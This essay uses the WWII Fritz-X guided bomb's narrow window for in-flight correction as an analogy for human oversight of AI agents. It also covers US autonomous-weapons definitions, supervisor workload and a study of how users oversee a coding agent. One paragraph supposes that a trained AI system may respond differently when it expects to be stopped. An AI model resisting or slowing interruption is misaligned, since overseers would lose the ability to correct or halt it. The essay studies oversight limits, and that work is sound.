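# The Fritz-X guided bomb and the limits of human override in semi-autonomous AI systems

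## What the Fritz-X was and what an override window is

The Fritz-X was a German bomb of the Second World War that an airman could steer by radio while it fell. It was an ordinary armour-piercing bomb fitted with a smoother nose, four stub wings and a box-shaped tail with a radio receiver and small movable control surfaces. It had no engine, weighed about 1,570 kg, including a 320 kg warhead, and could pierce about 130 mm of armour. A twin-engined Dornier Do 217 bomber usually carried it to about 5,500 m and released it about five kilometres from the target. The bombardier followed the bomb by eye, helped by a flare in its tail, and steered it with a joystick that sent signals to the tail controls. German industry built about 1,400, including trial models, and the Luftwaffe used them against warships in 1943 and 1944.

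The Fritz-X was steerable because ships can move while a bomb falls. Without air resistance, a bomb released at 5,500 m would take about 33 seconds to reach the sea, and air resistance makes the fall longer. A warship at 30 knots covers roughly 500 m in 33 seconds. A crew dropping unguided bombs has to guess where the ship will be, and the ship's captain can make the guess wrong by turning. Dive bombers had avoided this problem by releasing their bombs at low altitude, until anti-aircraft fire made this too dangerous. A steerable bomb let the crew stay high and adjust the bomb's path as the ship moved.

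The Fritz-X's greatest success came on 9 September 1943, the day after Italy's armistice with the Allies became public, when the Luftwaffe attacked the Italian battle fleet on its way to Allied-held ports. As Cox recounts in *Fritz X* (2018), a history for the US Navy, the Italians at first held their fire because they mistook the distant aircraft for the air cover the Allies had promised. In the afternoon six bombers attacked together. One bomb narrowly missed the battleship *Italia* and jammed her rudder. At about 15:45 another struck the flagship, *Roma*, passed through her and exploded under the keel, which flooded boiler rooms and disabled two of her four propeller shafts. Seven minutes later a second hit set off a forward magazine. By 16:15 *Roma* had capsized, broken in two and sunk, with the loss of 1,393 men.

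Two hits on a moving battleship from that height are impressive, but they do not show how much the steering contributed. By Cox's account, German aircraft had played cat and mouse with the fleet earlier in the day while they looked for the right position to attack from. Crews who could correct any error as the bomb fell would have had less reason to choose their position so carefully.

Histories of the glide bomb say that if the crew had not aimed it to come down roughly over the target, they could do little about it later. This is the claim to test here, and it matters beyond military history because people who supervise AI systems often count on being able to intervene once a system is running. If intervention can correct only small errors, or only early ones, much of such a system's safety depends on what people decided before they started it.

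The bombardier could correct the Fritz-X after release, both along the line of flight and to either side, but only by a few hundred metres in all. Allied scientists went to great lengths to build transmitters that would jam the radio link, which would have been pointless if commands sent during the fall had made no difference. The room for correction shrank as the bomb came down, so the crew could not fix a large aiming error late in the fall.

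### The time budget

An *override window* is the period in which a human command can still change the outcome enough to matter. For the Fritz-X, it opened when the bomb was released and closed before impact, at a point that depended on the command's purpose.

A *correction* changes a system's course so that it still achieves its intended result, as when the bombardier nudges the bomb back towards the ship. An *abort* prevents the intended result, for instance by steering the bomb into open water. The *point of no return* is the moment the override window closes for a given purpose, and it can differ between corrections and aborts. A bomb that is going to fall 200 m wide of a ship needs a large push to hit it and none to miss, while the reverse is true of a bomb on course for the middle of the deck.

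Whether a command arrives in time is a matter of simple bookkeeping. Write *t* for the *time to go*, meaning the time left before impact, and start counting when the first sign of trouble appears. The operator has to notice the sign (*n* seconds), decide what to do about it (*d*) and send the command (*s*), after which the command needs time to take physical effect (*e*). The command works only if

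*t* > *n* + *d* + *s* + *e*

For the Fritz-X, *n* and *d* depended on the bombardier, who had to judge from the positions of a flare and a ship which way the bomb was drifting and how hard to push the stick. The sending time *s* was negligible, because a radio signal crosses five kilometres in under 20 millionths of a second. If jamming cut the link, though, *s* became effectively infinite, and the bombardier could not correct the bomb however quickly he reacted.

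The last term depends on how far the point of impact had to move, because the tail controls could push the bomb sideways only so hard, so we can write it as *e*(*x*), the time needed to shift the impact by a distance *x*. Under a steady sideways push, the distance grows with the square of the time, so a quarter of the distance takes half the time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bombardier takes 2 seconds to notice an error and decide on a correction, and that the bomb then needs 10 seconds to move 100 m sideways. The window for a 100 m correction closes 12 seconds before impact. A 25 m correction needs only 5 seconds of movement, so its window closes 7 seconds before impact. With 9 seconds left, the bombardier can still correct a 25 m error but not a 100 m one.

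The larger the aiming error, the earlier the bombardier had to begin correcting it. Some errors were too large to correct even if he steered throughout the fall. For these, the override window had already closed when the bomb left the aircraft, even though his control stick worked.

The inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because a command can arrive in time and still be wrong. Steering was also continuous, so the bombardier was already watching when an error appeared and could start moving the control before deciding how far to push it. This makes *n* and *d* shorter than they would be for someone called to the controls from another task. But each new correction had to go through the stages of the budget again, with less time left than the one before.

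The Germans could do little to lengthen *t*, because gravity set the length of the window and the crew could not pause the bomb's fall to think. Time in free fall grows only with the square root of the height, so raising the release from 5,500 m to 8,000 m adds about seven seconds (again ignoring the air).

### What "semi-autonomous" means in US weapons policy

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for how the American military develops and uses weapons that do part of their work themselves. Its glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank, which would leave the weapon to choose among all the tanks of that model it came across.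 The definition does not guarantee that a person can intervene while the weapon runs, although the everyday use of "semi-autonomous" for systems that a person partly controls might suggest this.

So the definition depends on who picks the target. Once a human has picked it, the weapon may track the target, time the shot and home in by itself. The Department of Defense explicitly includes "fire and forget" munitions, among them missiles whose seekers lock on to a target only after launch. The crew firing such a missile relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. A weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous even if it accepts no commands after launch and so has an override window of zero length.

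The department also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is more autonomous because it selects targets as well as attacking them. Yet its design must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable levels of damage occur, even when the weapon has failed in some way. It is slightly odd that the definitions require a human stop only for the more autonomous of the two classes.

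In the terms used above, the supervised class has an abort window. Its definition does not require correction, since terminating an engagement is different from redirecting it. The phrase about unacceptable damage sets a time condition but gives no number of seconds, and whether the operator can meet it depends on the engagement. This is a difficulty for one of the uses that the Department of Defense exempts from special senior review, the defence of bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where the weapon's targets must be objects and not people. A sudden attack, or many missiles arriving at once, leaves very little *t* in which to fit *n* and *d*, so the supervisor may not have time to use the right to stop the weapon.

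The directive also sets requirements outside its glossary. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an engagement within a time and an area that match their commanders' intentions. If they cannot, they must end it or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Where a weapon uses AI, the department's ethical principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. These provisions narrow the gap but arguably do not close it. A missile that ends an engagement when it leaves its permitted area is following a limit that people set beforehand, which is valuable but is not a human command in flight. The department also sets no maximum time for a deactivation to take effect.

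The Fritz-X would probably not fit any of the directive's classes. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and the bomb's only automatic function was a gyroscope that kept it from rolling. Because the directive excludes a weapon that an operator steered until impact but covers a missile that nobody can call back, its classes are a poor guide to how much a person can still change after launch. That depends on how long the override window is and whether it allows correction, abort or neither.

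The definitions above come from the directive's January 2023 text. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and called for a review every year. A revised text may define the classes differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite but complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner published as the deadline arrived, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that human control had to be hard-coded into the systems.

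The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet this definition on paper and still leave its operator too few seconds to correct it. The memorandum uses "steerability" to mean shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is closer to aiming the bomb than to steering it with a joystick.

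### Carrying the budget over to AI

An *AI agent* is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and executing actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. The person supervising it, the *overseer*, is in something like the bombardier's position, with limited time to change an action already under way. The analogy holds to the extent that the same factors determine each term of the budget in both cases, which has to be checked term by term.

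Noticing and deciding carry over most directly, since a human does both. An AI agent's overseer is, if anything, worse placed than the bombardier, who had one flare to watch and knew exactly what a miss would look like. An agent may take hundreds of steps, most of them harmless, with nothing to mark the one that matters. Sending time also carries over, at least in form, because a stop command needs a working channel to whatever is executing the actions.

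The comparison is less exact for time to go. For software, *t* runs until the *commit*, the step at which an action takes effect and can no longer just be cancelled. Physics does not fix the length of *t*. An agent can delete a file in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to object. Its designers can also make it wait an hour or a week for approval before each deletion, which no bomb crew could do with a falling bomb. And unlike an explosion, some software actions can be undone after they take effect, for instance by restoring a backup.

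The time to take effect, *e*, differs in another way. The tail controls of the Fritz-X responded to a signal unless something had broken or the enemy was jamming. The bomb had no way to take account of a man's attempt to redirect it. A trained AI system may behave differently when the information it acts on includes the prospect of being stopped, and *e* then depends partly on how the system has learned to respond to interruption.

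## How the bomb was steered and how far it could still be moved

The bombardier steered the Fritz-X by line of sight, moving his joystick whenever the flare and the ship drifted apart. According to a wartime US air force bulletin reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, radio control meant that errors of calculation or judgment "can be corrected after firing". How large an error the bombardier could correct, and how late, depended on how quickly the bomb responded and how hard its tail could push it.

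### From the joystick to the tail

According to *The Dawn of the Smart Bomb* (Kopp, 2011), the bombardier followed the flare through the aircraft's ordinary bombsight. Smoke from some early flares blocked the view, and red and green flares also caused problems, so the Germans switched to a smokeless white or blue light. The flares were still not fully reliable, and a bomb whose flare failed was effectively unguided even if its radio worked.

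When the bombardier moved the joystick, the Kehl transmitter in the aircraft sent a signal to the Straßburg receiver in the bomb on one of eighteen preset frequencies between 48 and 50 MHz. The rocket-boosted Hs 293, Germany's other radio-steered anti-ship weapon, used the same link. *German Guided Missile Research*, an Allied intelligence report by Coles, Whitaker and colleagues, lists four audio tones for the link, presumably a pair for each steering axis, and a switching rate of ten cycles a second. The controls could produce a gentle push as well as a full one by spending more of each cycle on one side than on the other.

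Electromagnets in the bomb's tail moved small plates called spoilers, which stuck out slightly and disturbed the airflow. One pair swung the tail left or right, and another swung it up or down. This turned the bomb slightly away from its direction of travel, so the air struck its body and wings at an angle and pushed it off its path. The up-and-down pair changed how far forward the bomb flew before it hit the sea.

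A gyroscope kept the bomb from rolling by automatically moving a third pair of spoilers. Without it, the bombardier's joystick would have been useless, because if the bomb had rolled a quarter of a turn, a command to go left would have pushed it up or down.

After each movement of the stick, the bombardier looked again at the flare and the ship and adjusted his correction. This was hard because the joystick set the bomb's sideways acceleration, not its position. When he centred the stick, the bomb stopped accelerating sideways but kept most of the sideways speed it had gained. To stop the drift over the target, he had to start pushing the stick the other way before the flare reached it.

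The bombardier also had to allow for a delay before the bomb responded to a command. The best evidence on this comes from AZON, an American radio-steered bomb of the same period. *The Accuracy of the AZON Guided Bomb as Affected by Battle Conditions* (Anthony, Walker and DeSocio, 1964), a study for the US Army, describes its control characteristics as "very similar" to the Fritz-X's. AZON's rudder needed 0.7 seconds to swing fully to one side, and the bomb took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a command. Films of test drops show it weaving across the aiming line. Each full weave took at least about four seconds, because the bombardier had to give a command, see it work, cancel it, and then do the same on the other side. The last ten seconds of a fall therefore allowed only two or three such cycles.

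The weave was small when conditions were good. In 17 filmed drops from 15,000 ft (about 4,600 m), AZON bombs landed an average of 41.5 ft (13 m) to one side of the line. Anthony and colleagues concluded that, with controls as gentle as these, the operator's eyesight limits accuracy more than the strength of the steering does. Seen from 5,500 m, a 15 m error spans about 0.16 degrees, less than a third of the width of the full moon. The bombardier also had to judge how fast the error was changing, because where the bomb would land depended on its drift as well as its position.

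The Fritz-X bombardier used one stick to steer the bomb both left and right and in range, meaning along the line of flight. Range is harder to correct because the operator needs some idea of when the bomb will hit the ground, whereas steering left or right only requires keeping it on a line that runs through the target. AZON's designers wanted a weapon quickly, so they left out range steering and accepted that their bomb would suit only long, narrow targets such as bridges. The Germans needed range steering because a ship can turn broadside to the attack.

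### The limits of correction

Bogart (1980), in *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II*, puts the largest possible correction at 1,640 ft (about 500 m) along the line of flight and 1,150 ft (about 350 m) to the side. Some estimates are lower, at roughly 150 to 300 m for the total departure from an unguided fall. According to Bogart, the bombardier could get the full correction only if he took control immediately after the drop, and if he had not gained control within 15 seconds of release, the missile became "a free falling bomb".

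Even a few hundred metres of correction was large compared with ordinary aiming errors. According to Anthony and colleagues, American crews dropping unguided bombs from high altitude under ideal proving-ground conditions missed by an average of 52 m in range and 57 m to the side. In one heavily defended attack in Italy, the sideways errors of unguided bombs were about four times larger than normal. Four times 57 m is 228 m, which is still under 350 m. So if a crew aimed competently, the bombardier would usually have been able to correct the remaining error, provided he started early and the ship did nothing unexpected.

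A ship moving at 20 knots travels about 345 m in 33.5 seconds, almost exactly the Fritz-X's full sideways correction. A hard turn soon after the release could therefore use up most of the correction available to the bombardier. That would fit the view of Martin Bollinger, who has written a history of the German guided-bomb campaign. In an interview excerpted in Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014), he calls it "virtually impossible" to hit a ship that was making more than 20 knots and could fire back.

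### How reach shrinks during the fall

*Reach* is the greatest distance by which steering can still move the point of impact in the time left. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that the tail pushes the bomb sideways with a constant acceleration *a*. After *t* seconds the bomb has a sideways speed of *at*. Its average sideways speed over that period is half as much, so the distance it covers is

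reach = ½ × *a* × *t*²

where *t* is the time to go when the bombardier begins to steer. The bomb does not have to stop moving sideways before it lands, so he can hold the stick hard over until impact.

If full steering throughout a drag-free fall of 33.5 seconds moves the impact by 350 m, then the acceleration *a* is 2 × 350 ÷ 33.5², or about 0.62 metres per second squared, roughly a sixteenth of the acceleration of gravity. Fifteen seconds after release, with 18.5 seconds left, full steering can still move the impact by about 107 m. This falls to 31 m, about the width of a battleship, with 10 seconds left, and to 8 m with 5 seconds left.

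These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the assumption of a steady push is wrong. The force of the air on the bomb grows roughly with the square of the bomb's speed, and the air gets denser on the way down, so the steering was weak just after release and much stronger near the sea. The steady-push model therefore underestimates how far the bomb could still be moved late in the fall.

AZON gives some idea of the shortfall. After a drop from 15,000 ft, full rudder near the ground accelerated the bomb sideways at 28.3 ft (8.6 m) per second squared. Anthony and colleagues also found that the bomb's response to full rudder, as seen from the aircraft, stayed practically constant through the fall. Because the bomb was moving steadily further away, its actual sideways acceleration must have grown in proportion to its distance from the aircraft, and so roughly with the square of the time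 since release.

The same pattern can be applied to the Fritz-X while keeping its total reach at 350 m. A brief push with *u* seconds to go moves the impact by the speed it adds multiplied by *u*. Adding up these contributions from the moment steering begins gives

reach = 350 m × (6*x*² − 8*x*³ + 3*x*⁴)

where *x* is the time to go divided by 33.5 seconds. The two models compare as follows.

| Time to go | Time since release | Reach, steady push | Reach, growing push |
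|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 s | 0 s | 350 m | 350 m |
| 28.5 s | 5 s | 253 m | 346 m |
| 18.5 s | 15 s | 107 m | 267 m |
| 10 s | 23.5 s | 31 m | 121 m |
| 5 s | 28.5 s | 8 m | 38 m |

The growing-push model ends with a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 metres per second squared. This is a little under half the AZON figure, which seems plausible for a bomb more than three times as heavy. But the model probably understates the push early in the fall, because a bomb leaves the aircraft already moving forward and its tail has some grip on the air from the start. The real figures for the Fritz-X most likely lie between the two columns. Neither column includes the delay before the bomb responds. If that was 0.9 seconds, as with AZON, the 38 m in the last row drops to about 27 m.

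The models give different estimates of how much correction is lost by steering late. Under a steady push, steering in the opening seconds moves the bomb furthest, because the sideways speed gained then has the longest time to act, and a bombardier who waits five seconds loses almost 100 m of correction. Under a growing push, the same wait loses only about 4 m, and a second of steering has the most effect about 11 seconds before impact, when the bomb is moving fast but still has some way to fall. Bogart is right that the full correction required immediate control, but a short delay may have reduced it much less than that suggests.

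The choice of model makes little difference for large errors late in the fall. In both models, the bombardier could not correct a 200 m error with ten seconds left, and with five seconds left he could shift the bomb by at most about the width of the ship.

The 15-second rule is harder to explain, because the bomb's shrinking reach does not account for it by itself. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb falls about 1,100 m in its first 15 seconds, so a Fritz-X released at 5,500 m would still have been some 4,400 m up. According to the table, it could still have moved between 107 and 267 m sideways. That is less than at release, but it is three to eight times the width of a battleship, so the bomb would not have been in free fall in any ordinary sense.

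Bogart does not explain it either, and Kopp describes the guidance equipment in some detail without mentioning a time limit. The limit may have had to do with seeing the bomb. Bogart says the aircraft throttled back after release so that the bomb would move ahead of it and the bombardier could find it in his sight. A bombardier who had not found the flare after 15 seconds may have had little chance of finding it at all. In that case, 15 seconds would have been the deadline for starting to steer, and a bombardier who met it could keep making corrections until much later. This is a guess, and the figure itself is somewhat uncertain because Bogart is so far the only source for it.

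### Accuracy in tests and in combat

In tests, a skilled bombardier could put half his bombs within 15 m of the aiming point and about 90 per cent within 30 m. Kopp reports a trial circular error probable of 100 ft, meaning that half the bombs landed within about 30 m, twice the distance in the first figure. Even that is accurate for a bomb dropped from several kilometres up, and a bombardier could hardly have achieved it by aim alone.

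The results probably depended partly on who was steering. Kopp estimates that trials and training used up about half of all the bombs the Germans built. The Fritz-X and the Hs 293 had both passed their acceptance tests by early 1941 but did not enter service until 1943. Bogart attributes the delay to the many small problems of teaching regular crews to use them.

Combat results were far worse than the 50 per cent hit rate Bollinger gives for operational testing. He counted 903 sorties carrying about 1,200 guided weapons of both types. Crews launched about 700 of them, and about 470 of those responded to guidance. At most 51 hit a ship or landed close enough to damage one. That works out at one in 24 of the weapons carried, one in 14 of those launched and one in nine of those that responded.

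Mechanical failure explains part of the gap. About a third of the launched weapons did not respond to guidance, which was not unusual for the technology. One American squadron training with AZON found 50 of its 108 bombs defective, and another had 31 defects in a sample of 98.

But the one-in-nine figure counts only weapons that obeyed the joystick, and at least eight in nine of those did no damage. Some of the reasons had little to do with the men steering. Bombardiers had to follow both the flare and the ship through cloud and smoke, and Allied fighters drove the Germans to attack at dusk or at night, which Bollinger says measurably reduced accuracy. Jamming probably contributed later in the war.

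Steering also gets worse under fire. Anthony and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fritz-X's errors were 6.6 times larger in combat than in training, compared with 2.3 times for the Hs 293. Applied to the 15 m test figure, this would mean that half the bombs missed by about 100 m or more, roughly three times the width of a battleship. They admit that the estimate is based on "somewhat fragmentary information", and they give the Fritz-X's release height as about 1,500 ft, which must be a mistake. I would therefore trust the finding that errors grew in combat more than the exact ratio.

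AZON's record is better documented and supports the same conclusion. In Burma, where opposition was light, some attacks were as accurate as training. The worst results came from Italy, where crews attacked the Avisio viaduct along a gorge lined with anti-aircraft guns while enemy fighters came at them. There AZON's sideways errors were more than 18 times those in training. The films show hardly any sign of steering and no last-minute corrections. Stress therefore seems to have done more than make the bombardiers clumsy, since clumsy steering should have made the bombs weave more widely.

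Anthony and colleagues think each bombardier most likely gave his best bomb one or two long bursts of control early in the fall, then stopped steering so the pilot could take evasive action. They call this "pure speculation" because they could not find any of the men to ask. If this is right, the bombs at Avisio still had a working radio link and could have been moved for many seconds after the bombardiers stopped steering them.

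The same researchers also tested in the laboratory how distraction affects steering. They asked an operator to hold a moving spot of light on a line while repeating aloud words he heard through earphones, three every second. The extra task did little harm when the spot responded immediately, but it made his steering much worse when the response was delayed by one second, about as long as AZON's lag. A delayed response might therefore have been a particular handicap in battle, where a bombardier under attack presumably had more to distract him than the operator did.

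### Why the hit counts disagree

The Luftwaffe's own figures were much higher than Bollinger's. Kopp cites German claims that the bomber wings KG 40 and KG 100 hit with 31 and 55 per cent of their weapons respectively. These figures are for the Hs 293 only, so they are not direct evidence about the Fritz-X, but Bollinger's count also includes the Hs 293 and is far lower.

An Allied count from the end of the war falls in between. Dryden, Pickering and colleagues (1946) reported to the US Army Air Forces that five of 28 Fritz-X bombs hit (18 per cent), sinking one ship and damaging four. For the Hs 293, they list 159 missiles and 11 ships sunk or damaged, a hit rate of about 7 per cent if each ship was hit once. They took these results as a sign that steering by direct sight would probably never be very accurate.

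Some of the disagreement comes from dividing the hits by different totals. Bollinger's own figures run from 4 to 11 per cent, depending on whether the total is weapons carried, launched or responding. Dryden and colleagues do not explain where their 28 comes from. If it was the number of bombs that Allied observers recognised as guided, it would leave out many that failed or fell far from any ship, and the hit rate would look better than it was.

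The hits are uncertain too. German crews judged results from several kilometres away, often under attack and in poor light, and could easily have mistaken a near miss for a hit or claimed another aircraft's success. Allied ships often came under attack from guided bombs, dive bombers and torpedoes at the same time, and the authorities sometimes hid the cause of a loss by blaming a conventional weapon. The crews' errors push the German figures up, while Allied secrecy could have led later historians to miss some real hits.

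Differing definitions also make the totals harder to compare, even when people use the same evidence. Bollinger gives 17 to 24 ships sunk and 14 to 21 damaged. The naval history site Naval Gazing, working mainly from the book *Warriors and Wizards*, lists 13 ships definitely sunk and five possibly sunk, six written off or scuttled, nine badly damaged and 12 lightly damaged. If the ships written off or scuttled count as sunk, the upper figures match, at 24 sunk and 21 damaged.

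Bollinger's figure of one in nine is the most useful of these for judging the steering, because it leaves out weapons that never launched or never responded. But it combines two quite different weapons and counts damaging near misses as successes. It also does not distinguish between bombs the crew aimed too badly for steering to correct and bombs that could have reached the target until the bombardier steered them wrongly or stopped steering.

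## What the launch aircraft gave up to keep control

The aircraft had to fly dangerously for as long as the bombardier steered the bomb, which gave him a reason to stop. An ordinary bomber could turn for home as soon as it had dropped its bombs. After dropping a Fritz-X, the pilot had to slow down and then hold a straight and level course for the rest of the fall, so that the bombardier could keep both the bomb and the ship in view.

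### Why the pilot slowed down

A falling bomb starts with the forward speed of the aircraft that dropped it. Without air resistance, it would stay directly underneath the aircraft as long as the aircraft kept its speed. Air slows the bomb, so the aircraft overruns it and the bombardier loses sight of it below and behind him. The ship is still well ahead of him, so he can hardly line up the bomb's flare with it.

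The pilot slowed down, which let the bomb get ahead of the aircraft and closer to the bombardier's line of sight to the ship. Bogart mentions only throttling back, but in other accounts the pilot pulled up into a steep climb and then levelled out. Climbing slows an aircraft more quickly than throttling back because it converts speed into height.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much this helped. Suppose the crew releases the bomb at 5,500 m, five kilometres short of a stationary ship, and ignore air resistance. The aircraft must fly at about 149 m per second for the bomb to reach the ship. The table gives the angle the bombardier sees between the bomb and the ship if the aircraft keeps that speed and if it slows to 109 m per second immediately after release.

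| Time since release | Angle at constant speed | Angle after slowing by 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 33° | 4° |
| 20 s | 20° | 5° |
| 30 s | 5° | 2° |

Seen from an aircraft at constant speed, the bomb and the ship line up only in the last few seconds, when steering can barely move the point of impact. Seen from the slower aircraft, they are within about five degrees of each other from the tenth second onwards. The figure of 40 m per second is invented, and a real bomb would lag somewhat in both cases.

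Slowing down, which made steering possible, also used up some of the time for it. An aircraft that loses 40 m per second purely by climbing gains about 530 m of height, which takes about 12 seconds on a 20-degree slope. With the nose pointing up, the bombardier probably saw little of what was below him. If he found the flare only when the aircraft levelled out, 12 seconds after release, his reach would fall from the full 350 m to 144 m under the steady-push model or 303 m under the growing-push model. A 12-second climb would also fit the guess that Bogart's 15-second limit was a deadline for finding the bomb, since it would leave the crew only a few seconds to spare.

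### The price of flying straight

A turn would have misled the bombardier even if he kept the flare in sight, because he judged the bomb's course by where the flare appeared against the sea, and that depended on the aircraft's position. Twenty seconds after release, the bomb has fallen about 2,000 of its 5,500 m. If the aircraft moves 100 m sideways at that moment, a bomb exactly on the line to the ship will seem to be heading for a point about 180 m to one side of it. The bombardier would then start to correct an apparent error caused by the aircraft's movement.

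Cox calls the straight and level flight a key weakness of the weapon and says that fighters were the best defence against it. At 109 m per second, the bomber covers about 3.7 km while the bomb falls, along a straight line that anyone watching can extend by eye to predict its position. In return, being able to steer the bomb spared the crew some guesswork about the ship's position.

The danger of flying straight depended on the defenses the aircraft faced. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German "Fritz X" Guided Bomb* gives a release height of 20,000 ft (about 6,100 m), above the most effective anti-aircraft fire. The crews that sank *Roma* were too high for the Italian guns and met no Allied fighters, so they could fly straight at little risk, unlike later crews. According to Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293*, the bomber that launched the Hs 293 could not dodge anti-aircraft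 fire either, even though the missile outranged most ships' guns.

The weapon also kept the bombardier occupied. He had one joystick and could follow one flare, so he could not start on a second bomb until the first had landed. Each of the six bombers that attacked the Italian fleet carried one Fritz-X. An ordinary bomber could drop its whole load in one pass, and its crew had nothing more to do with the bombs after that.

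All this effort was wasted if the bombardier could not see the target. Cox says the Allies quickly learned that making smoke was a very effective defence. Smoke did not affect the radio link, and the bomb still responded to every command. But the bombardier could no longer compare the flare with the ship, so *n*, the time to notice an error, became infinite in the time budget. Cloud had the same effect, and the crew could not always fly below it because the bomb had to be released from at least 4,000 m.

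The alternative was to let the bomb find the ship by itself. The US Navy did this against Japan in 1945 with the Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar. Crews did not have to steer the Bat after release, but it reportedly could not tell targets apart when several objects were close together. Modern "fire and forget" missiles, which let the crew turn away at once, involve a similar trade-off.

An override window therefore constrains the supervisor as well as the system. The Fritz-X's window stayed open only while the joystick and radio worked, the pilot stayed on course, the bombardier kept watching, and the air between him and the ship was clear. If the pilot turned away to save the aircraft, he closed the window, as the AZON crews over the Avisio viaduct may have done.

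### How many systems one person can supervise

The bombardier is the extreme case of a problem that robotics researchers have tried to put into numbers. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can run effectively *fan-out*. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. The estimate is

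fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat the result as an upper limit and assume that the robots are identical and that none depends on another's work.

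For the Fritz-X, neglect time was practically zero, so a bombardier could control only one bomb at a time. Even if he could have looked away for three seconds without harm, the formula would give only about 1.1 bombs, because he was guiding the bomb for most of a 33-second fall. Olsen and Goodrich put driving a car in the same class.

If each AI agent needs two minutes of attention after every ten minutes alone, the formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. The overseer spends two minutes on each agent in turn and finishes with the sixth after 12 minutes, just as the first needs attention again. This schedule leaves no free time and assumes that the overseer can pick up each agent's work instantly. Crandall and colleagues point out that people need time to catch up when they return to a robot, and that its performance may keep falling while they do. If catching up takes one minute, each visit lasts three,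 and the formula gives 4.3, so the overseer can manage four agents. Olsen and Goodrich add that short-term memory limits how many robots a person can keep track of, and that each robot takes more effort as their number grows.

Averages also hide the times when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, estimates how busy one operator would be helping ten robots. On the most demanding of its four tasks, handling a test tube, each robot needed 42 seconds of help per 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would occupy the operator 31 per cent of the time. By that measure, one person could look after about 30 robots. But if calls for help came at random, even with only ten robots roughly one call in four would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. The paper warns that its averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and suggests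 that a robot awaiting help should pause, which loses time but does no damage.

The formula has a deeper problem for safety, because neglect time measures how long a system stays productive, not how long it stays harmless. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that quickly approaches its goal while heading into a dead end. An AI agent could do nine minutes of useful work and delete the wrong files in the tenth, and by the usual measure its neglect time would still be about ten minutes.

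Suppose that each of the six agents sometimes makes a mistake that takes effect three minutes later, and that the overseer needs one minute to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. The overseer must return within two minutes of the mistake. If mistakes happen at random moments during the ten minutes an agent is left alone, the overseer will catch in time only the one in five that happen in the last two minutes. To catch them all, the overseer can leave an agent alone for at most two minutes. Replacing ten minutes with two in the formula gives 2 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2, so the safe number of agents falls from six to two. If a mistake takes effect in less than a minute, the overseer cannot stop it in time even when watching a single agent.

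Trust can make the estimate worse if neglect time is measured by how long people actually leave a robot alone. Olsen and Goodrich note that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. By the same reasoning, an overseer who trusts an agent too much will step in later, which lengthens the measured neglect time. The formula will then allow that person more agents, although the agents are no safer.

Some research suggests that fan-out underestimates the workable team size. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team always equalled or exceeded fan-out. But this result concerns total output, which can rise even if some robots wait or make mistakes. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that they say is more accurate than those based on neglect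 time. Fan-out is probably best treated as a rough guide to workload, with a separate check on how quickly errors can do harm.

### How people oversee AI agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people divide their attention when they can choose. Much of the study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

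Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, but the news site The Decoder described the rise in interruptions as slight.

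Both readings are possible, because the study counts the interruptions people made, not the ones they should have made. Across all users, only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they supplied context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. They may also have given Claude harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they watched.

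On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of actions in complex tasks. These are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share is lower for complex tasks partly because approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. The agent can help by asking for attention, and Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The data come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly concern programming, where results are unusually easy to test.

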